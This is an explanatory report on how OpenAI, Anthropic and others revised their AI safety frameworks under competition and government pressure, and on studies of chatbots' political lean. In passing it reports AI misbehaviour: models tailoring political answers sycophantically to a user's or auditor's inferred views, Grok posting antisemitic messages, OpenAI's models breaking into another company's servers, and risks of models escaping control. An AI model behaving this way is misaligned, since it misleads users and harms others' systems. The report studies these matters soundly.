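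The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only on three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to prove it.

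OpenAI wrote that the third condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The clause's public notice requirement does not apply to this ordinary judgment, so a rival's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standards a little without any announcement.

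Anthropic's clause became broader with each rewrite. In the original RSP of 2023, according to Williams and Freund, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The clause is in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite. Under it, the company might lower its required safeguards on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

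OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's in two respects. It applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival would soon cross a threshold. It also requires OpenAI to stay more careful than the rival, a condition Anthropic did not set for itself.

The problem with both clauses is that small risks add up. Suppose a careless developer's release creates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and five other developers then relax their own safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that it added only a tenth of the risk the first release created, but together they raise the total from 2 to 3 percent.

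The problem gets worse as more companies follow, if each compares its step with the risk that already exists. The first follower adds 0.2 percentage points to a risk of 2 percent, a 10 percent increase. The fifth adds the same amount to a risk of 2.8 percent, an increase of only about 7 percent. OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully" raise the overall risk would prevent this buildup only if someone added up the steps. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival would stop the followers from becoming as careless as the first developer, but all five could end up only slightly more careful.

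Whether the risks from different developers add up depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants to design a weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, so developers that loosen their safeguards after a competitor does could be right that they add little risk. The marginal-risk argument is much weaker when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, because each poorly guarded model is a separate chance of disaster. Yet OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement as well as weapons.

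### How far competition explains OpenAI's 2025 revision

The marginal-risk clause is clear evidence that OpenAI was considering its rivals when it revised the framework. But adding the clause did not immediately loosen any safeguard. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI attributed the rest of the revision to its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that its framework tracks. It explained that the framework now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and sudden or irreversible, and that it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and argued that persuasion still needs the company's attention, even if society must also respond to it. OpenAI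 did not mention rivals in its explanation, though competition could have made a shorter list attractive.

Speed is a more likely link between competition and looser safety frameworks. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up with the "faster cadence". The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company under pressure from rivals would have reason to do both, though better automated tests could also shorten reviews without making them worse.

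Critics made the more basic complaint that the framework promises too little for any clause to weaken it. A study by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. A commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If these critics are right, competition can affect what OpenAI does without the company invoking its marginal-risk clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

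### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Version 2.2 of the RSP opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, and the company could not put them in place at once, it had to find interim measures that were equally good. If it could not find any, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the original model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model as capable as the one it could not protect.

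Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the general promise with two lists. The first contains safeguards the company expects to achieve whatever others do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy required for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, is now on the second list.

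Anthropic also removed a lower threshold, for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. Williams and Freund point out that the industry recommendations still call for a strong argument of this kind, but only at the higher threshold.

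Two new kinds of document partly replace the old commitments. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company went ahead with them. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

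The new policy handles marginal risk more openly than the old footnote did. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparison with its rivals, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. In the example above, it would have to report the 3 percent as well as its own 0.2. These rules disclose the reasoning, but they don't prevent five companies from each adding a small amount of risk.

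An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to other developers:

- If it has, or will soon have, an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections and delay until it does.
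- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead follows the logic of the race model, in which a leader uses its margin over the second team to take more precautions. The appendix does not cover what may be the most common situation, in which several developers are roughly level and some of them are careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it remains bound to its own list of safeguards and to the Risk Reports.

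The rewrite also changed the starting point. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from less demanding ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In Arden and Birk's game, two companies that begin strict and stay strict until the other defects earn 10 each, while two that each wait for the other to be strict stay at 7, even though both have a conditional rule. Anthropic kept all its current protections, so the waiting applies only to the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

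Later versions made only small changes to this structure. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and at the end of the month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains the appendix on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic described three difficulties with the old policy. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

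Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and efforts on safety had made little progress at the federal level.

The last difficulty was that one company might be unable to build the highest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged the necessary standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from the national security community.

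None of these reasons is enough to explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company with ambiguous thresholds can write better ones or treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as Anthropic said it had been doing. A promise to pause matters precisely when a company cannot protect a model, and the old policy required Anthropic to stop in that case. A full explanation also has to show why stopping would be the wrong response.

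The introduction to Anthropic's new policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem" created by competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The political reason for the change is related, because a law that bound every developer would remove the problem.

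The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a note judging that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold. The company said, however, that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, since the ASL-3 security it required was already in place, but the next one up would have required protection against theft by states.

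Anthropic's account serves its own interests because it presents dropping a costly promise as good for safety. A pause would also have cost the company revenue, and wanting to avoid that loss would have led to the same change. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation, since keeping it would be expensive. But the promise doesn't restrict Anthropic until it has such a lead, which will be hard to establish while rivals keep their best models private.

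### The charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it. He accepts that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from the implied promise to pause, as Williams and Freund report, but he does not consider it a betrayal. He says he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally as the company learned from it. In earlier writing, he presented if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation and recommended escape clauses in case careless rivals pressed ahead. Since he thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", he prefers a policy that makes risks public to one that depends on a single company pausing.

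Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had for years described the RSP to outsiders as a promise the company would keep even when it became hard to keep, and that some people chose jobs because of it. They argue that a company has not made a commitment if it can rewrite the terms as soon as they become inconvenient.

The old text partly supports both sides. It allowed the board to change the policy, and a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if rivals were careless, so a careful reader could have known in 2025 that the promise had limits. But the promise was in the document's first sentence, while the exception was in its seventeenth footnote. Anthropic also replaced the rule without using the exception, whose condition had not been met. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

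The charge is therefore stronger when applied to what Anthropic let people believe than to what it actually wrote. Williams and Freund similarly fault the company for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding, though they had never thought a pause likely.

They still prefer the new version, which states the limits openly, to either alternative. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would put less careful companies ahead. Or it could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Their main worry is that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker promise without copying the Risk Reports. They also think that a company facing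 a collective action problem should campaign harder for laws that would solve it.

### The Pentagon as a possible cause

Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum at a meeting on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, but the meeting itself could not have caused the change. Anthropic released a 19-page policy, a roadmap and its first Risk Report that day, and its board had to approve the rewrite, so the work must have started well before.

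The Pentagon may have pressured Anthropic earlier, since their dispute began in autumn 2025. But dropping the promise to pause did not meet any demand known from the emails or the court findings. If Anthropic had been trying to please the Pentagon, it would more likely have conceded the point in dispute, which Amodei publicly refused to do two days later.

Pressure from the Pentagon could conceivably have contributed to Anthropic's policy change. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might withdraw a model during an operation, and a military customer could have disliked the old policy because it required Anthropic to withdraw a model it could not make safe. However, no published account suggests that anyone raised this concern. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Pentagon, but that proves little either way, since a company that had yielded to pressure would be unlikely to say so.

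OpenAI's history is better evidence that a developer can make this kind of change without the Pentagon's demand. In April 2025, nine months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language from suppliers, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct. If Anthropic's announcement is accurate, government did influence the company in a broader way, by declining to pass rules that would also have bound its competitors. That failure to regulate is different from a threat against one company.

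### Proposals for agreed limits

If competition causes developers to loosen their safeguards, the obvious remedy is to bind all of them at once. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop", because the cost of building it was falling and the number of builders was rising. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

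Three years later the company's tone had changed. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 22 November he proposed that developers commit not to cross shared limits on AI capability until their ability to monitor and understand AI reached a specified milestone. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring could improve.

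Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November. They proposed that every company should show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed limit, which could rise as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited its pause in training that September, and the resulting competitive disadvantage, as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind.

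OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, because a company that has paused would like its rivals to pause too, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The game shows why a strict company would want it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Arden would have the same difficulty if it could not see Birk's tests. OpenAI also argued that commercial rivalry gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power.

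An agreed limit requires a measure, and OpenAI proposed perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, while one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

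Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI published its own figures, but InfoCom notes that they came from the company's internal code and that outsiders could not verify them.

A perplexity limit could also shift competition to parts of training that it does not measure. Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If reinforcement learning makes a model more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text, a company can stay within the limit and still pull ahead of its competitors.

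The race model suggests another reason for caution about publishing such figures. In the model, the race was more dangerous when the teams knew everyone's capabilities, because a team with a small lead cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams had no agreement, and noted that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Published figures would therefore help if binding limits came with them, but without limits they might mainly show each company how close its rivals are.

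A limit removes the motive to be loose only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the game between Arden and Birk, a fine on loose companies would have to exceed 3, the difference between 13 and 10. Each company would then do better by being strict, whatever the other did. Altman and Brockman did not specify how to enforce the limits or what governments would do, though Amodei had presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development a few hours earlier.

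The companies already had one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but not legally enforceable, and that Altman wanted to use it as the basis for talks about perplexity. All six companies are American, and a limit that bound only them would leave DeepSeek and other Chinese developers free to earn the payoff of 13 that goes to the only company with a loose framework.

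## The change of US administration and rules on political neutrality in models

AI developers had already made voluntary pledges to a president before they signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made a set of promises to Joe Biden's White House. After Donald Trump took office eighteen months later, the government wanted something different from these companies, although Congress had passed no new law.

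Trump's administration pressed developers over political bias in AI models in three ways, none of which required Congress. It cancelled orders issued by Biden, which removed duties on companies and signalled that nobody would be checking their old promises. It told agencies to buy only from suppliers that met its conditions. It also criticized companies publicly, which left them to guess whether a lost contract or an investigation would follow. Biden's officials had asked companies to study how AI discriminates against people, but Trump's officials regarded much of that work as a form of bias.

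### The 2023 commitments and the January 2025 orders

In the 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release and to invest in cybersecurity to protect sensitive AI data, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). They also promised to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The commitments carried no penalties, and researchers later found that companies had kept them unevenly.

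Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed his own, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The revocation did not cancel the 2023 commitments, because the companies had made them separately from Biden's order, but the officials who had received them had left office. By early March 2025 Anthropic had deleted several of the commitments from its online transparency hub, including pledges to share risk information and to research bias and discrimination. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletions. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the company appeared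 to have given no notice, and its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images stayed up.

Anthropic's choice of which pledges to delete looks like an adjustment to the new government, which was hostile to bias research but supported action against abusive images. This explanation fits the deletion of the information-sharing pledge less well. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) was again using the hub to report how it was meeting them. The evidence shows that Anthropic changed what it displayed, but not that it stopped the work it had pledged to do.

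### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order on the AI that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order itself, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is more restrained. In it Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but that, as a buyer, it was obliged to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

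Agencies may buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that developers have built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

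The neutrality principle has a large exception for disclosure. A developer that instructs its model to speak favourably of affirmative action can probably still sell to the government if it publishes the instruction, because users can then see the developer's judgment. If it also trained the model to misreport studies of affirmative action, disclosure would not help, since the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

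All the order's examples of bias lean left. They include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. A developer trying to comply would therefore have much more reason to worry about left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

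Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the implementing guidance on 11 December, three weeks after Trump's deadline. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets the agency buying a model decide whether the model complies, and sets no test or passing score. An agency must ask the seller for at least the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

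An agency may ask for more information if it needs to, for instance because the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the results of bias tests, and a list of the outputs that safety filters block. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, which would include China's content rules. But Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

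If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model. These terms apply to new contracts, and agencies should add them to existing ones where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, so the classified work at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon falls largely outside the rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the rules to its staff in an acquisition letter in May. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

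Lawyers and critics disagree about how much the guidance matters. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government buys so much, but also notes that it bans no particular model. Lawfare objects that sellers assess their own products and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The second objection is slightly overstated, because the guidance says to amend existing contracts before extending them. Large developers already published most of what the guidance requires at minimum. It gave them a reason to publish bias tests but little reason to retrain their models.

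### What developers changed, and when

Several developers had already revised their rules or their models before the July order.

| Date | Government | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | OpenAI publishes its first Model Spec, with objectivity as a default |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and calls for AI free from ideological bias | |
| 12 February 2025 | | OpenAI adds "intellectual freedom" to the Model Spec |
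| April 2025 | | Meta reports that Llama 4 is less slanted than its predecessor |
| Early July 2025 | | xAI tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the order on federal purchasing | |
| 9 October 2025 | | OpenAI publishes a test of political bias |
| October 2025 | Trump's AI adviser accuses Anthropic of "woke AI" | |
| 13 November 2025 | | Anthropic publishes an even-handedness score |
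| 11 December 2025 | Vought issues the guidance | |

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the first version, OpenAI already told them to take an objective point of view by default and not to try to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 update, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), put more weight on answering. OpenAI said models should give thoughtful replies to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", and that no idea is inherently off limits. OpenAI's later post *Intellectual freedom by design* again promised objectivity by default and added that users should be able to adjust how ChatGPT behaves.

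Meta presented its change as a technical correction. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on such topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It also reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate similar to Grok's.

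xAI's changes were the most abrupt. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered with misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. That month xAI also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

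Anthropic published its score after a public attack. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of producing "woke AI" and trying to force it on the population through regulation. Amodei replied that a Stanford study of user perceptions had rated many other companies' models as more biased, and that Anthropic's latest models were making rapid progress towards "political neutrality". He added that no developer fully controls its models' answers and that anyone can pick out replies to make a model look slanted.

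About three weeks later Anthropic released its test, which gives a model pairs of requests for opposing positions, such as arguments for and against the same policy, and checks whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Llama 4's score appears inconsistent with Meta's claim to have matched Grok, though the two companies measured different things. Vought's guidance, issued four weeks after Anthropic's post, lists tests with "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of what sellers might disclose, an idea the government may have borrowed from the developers.

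### Whether the answers moved

Comparing a model's answers before and after a change of government is harder than comparing two versions of a policy. Companies constantly update and withdraw models, and as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, researchers cannot go back and put new questions to last year's chatbot. They can measure a shift only if someone saved the old answers.

One such shift came too early for Trump to have caused it. In *“Turning right”?*, Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) ran more than 3,000 tests on successive versions of ChatGPT with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Newer versions stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but showed a statistically significant shift to the right. The version labels given in ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* date them to June and November 2023, a year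 before the election.

*Changing Tunes* covers more companies. It put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. The models also hedged more over time. All three companies sell to the same government, so the study has no unexposed group that could show whether the government caused these changes.

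Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right among mainstream chatbots, except in Grok. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research quiz, asked each question three times, and compared the results with earlier ones by David Rozado, who studies bias in AI. Grok's shift appeared only on the Political Compass Test. The Pew quiz still placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". The researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the July order, refused such questions far more often than the previous version. A refusal keeps a company out of trouble with either party, so a study that looks only at whether answers lean left or right can miss a response to political pressure.

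A Washington Post test in June 2026, nearly a year after the order, found that most models still leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* give the shares of answers that presented only one side's arguments or both:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
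|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. In October 2025, the company had estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. Both figures could be roughly right, because most people do not ask ChatGPT about political issues such as the death penalty. But OpenAI's figure is weak evidence of how the model treats the questions that the July order was about.

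These results cover a single point in time, so they cannot show a trend. They also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the usual left lean in six models, then repeated questions while changing only the stated identity of the person asking. When that person was a conservative Republican, the answers shifted substantially. Some of the lean that auditors find may therefore come from models adapting their answers to the auditor's presumed views.

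For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each one, an invented user with a randomly assigned political identity revealed their views through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted refusals separately.

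Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. A single AI judge scored both sets, with 50 conversations for each type of user. Grok 3 seldom took a position, but when it did, it agreed with the user, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with them. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones.

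An ordinary bias score would have hidden most of this, because the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72 if every refusal counts as a neutral 5. However, Grok 3 answered so rarely that some averages rest on a couple of dozen answers, and Timoneda had not registered the February conversations in advance. He also stresses that the data cannot show whether xAI intended the change.

Another test found Grok becoming less even-handed. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, scored how similarly models write about matched topics, such as Obama and Reagan. Grok 4.1 Fast came first among seven commercial models with 47.4 percent, and Grok 4.3 came last with 25.2 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast is a quicker, cheaper variant, so the two are not strictly successive versions of the same product.

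### Compliance in advance, correction or appeal to users

The suspicion that companies complied in advance rests mostly on timing. OpenAI updated its Model Spec less than three weeks after Trump called for AI without ideological bias, and five months before he attached that demand to federal contracts. In *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, Kowatek suggested that OpenAI might be trying to win the new administration's favour, but also saw a broader shift in Silicon Valley's idea of AI safety. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, treat the administration's pressure on companies as an attempt to steer models politically, and warn that the techniques developers use to make models safe can also be used for censorship.

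OpenAI's default of objectivity predates the election, however, which weakens the case that political pressure produced it. The February update did not create the rule, though it may have changed the emphasis to please Washington. Anthropic's score is more likely to be a product of pressure, since Amodei cited progress on neutrality in reply to an accusation from the White House. Even so, the company must have begun building the test before it knew how the quarrel would end.

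The companies also had real political bias in their models to correct. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of Christianity's harms when asked to attack it, but when asked to attack Islam, it refused a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's average did not differ significantly from zero. In the Post's test, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model leaned left almost as often as OpenAI's, so shared training data is a likelier source of the lean than American companies' choices alone. But a left-leaning answer is not always biased. The Decoder notes that the right-leaning position on some of the Post's topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

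If developers had mainly wanted to correct bias, their models should have changed more. Phan and colleagues showed that reducing bias need not take much training data. They trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts and raised its score for even treatment from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, higher than any commercial model they tested. Large companies may have found this harder to do at scale, or may have cared more about showing a neutral policy than about making their models neutral.

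User preferences also give companies a reason to look neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers to 30 political questions by 24 models from eight companies. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), this line of research finds that people perceive a left slant in many models and prefer more neutral answers. But Brookings notes that users also tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, which gives companies a commercial reason to agree with them. A company can do both by publicly declaring neutrality while its model agrees with users in individual conversations.

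Timoneda's results for OpenAI fit that pattern. GPT-5.5 answered 93 percent of his abortion questions, giving strongly liberal users an average of 8.40 and strongly conservative users 4.82. Claude differed in how often it took a position, doing so in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda adds that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed. An agency that read both documents before buying a model would not learn about either pattern.

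Grok is the clearest case of a model whose politics shifted, but US government pressure was probably not the cause. Timoneda notes that xAI's leaders had presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, and that the company promised in 2023 to make it more politically neutral after an early audit found that it leaned left. Musk had also fallen out with Trump before he edited Grok in July 2025. His own views explain those edits better than a wish to please the president.

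## Laws, investigations and safety incidents that changed policies

Trump's order on "woke AI" asked developers mainly for documents that most of them already published. The European Union and California go further and expect developers to write a safety framework, follow it and explain any change to it. In 2026, after its models broke into another company's servers, OpenAI adopted restrictions that neither the European Union nor California had specified.

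### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies may follow the code of practice to meet these duties or show in other ways that they comply, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until a year later.

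California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law's text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Signatories with the most advanced models (the Act presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations) | Those with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
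| What the framework covers | Risk tiers, the safeguards each tier needs, the criteria for accepting a risk, and who is responsible | Danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models |
| After a change | Changelog saying how and why; new version to the AI Office within five business days | New version and a justification on the company's website within 30 days, if the change is material |

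Both texts build on what developers were already doing. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little. The law makes these frameworks harder to abandon and lists topics they must address, but it did not cause companies to invent them.

Suppose that Halden, the invented developer, falls under both regimes and loosens its framework on Friday 4 December 2026. Halden must send the new text to the AI Office by 11 December. Californians may have to wait until 3 January for the text and the reasons, and Halden could release a model under the looser rules before then. Neither regulator has to approve the change first. SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification, so Halden could write that its rivals had loosened their frameworks. The EU code gives a regulator more grounds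 to object, because it asks for a framework that is "state-of-the-art" and keeps risks acceptable.

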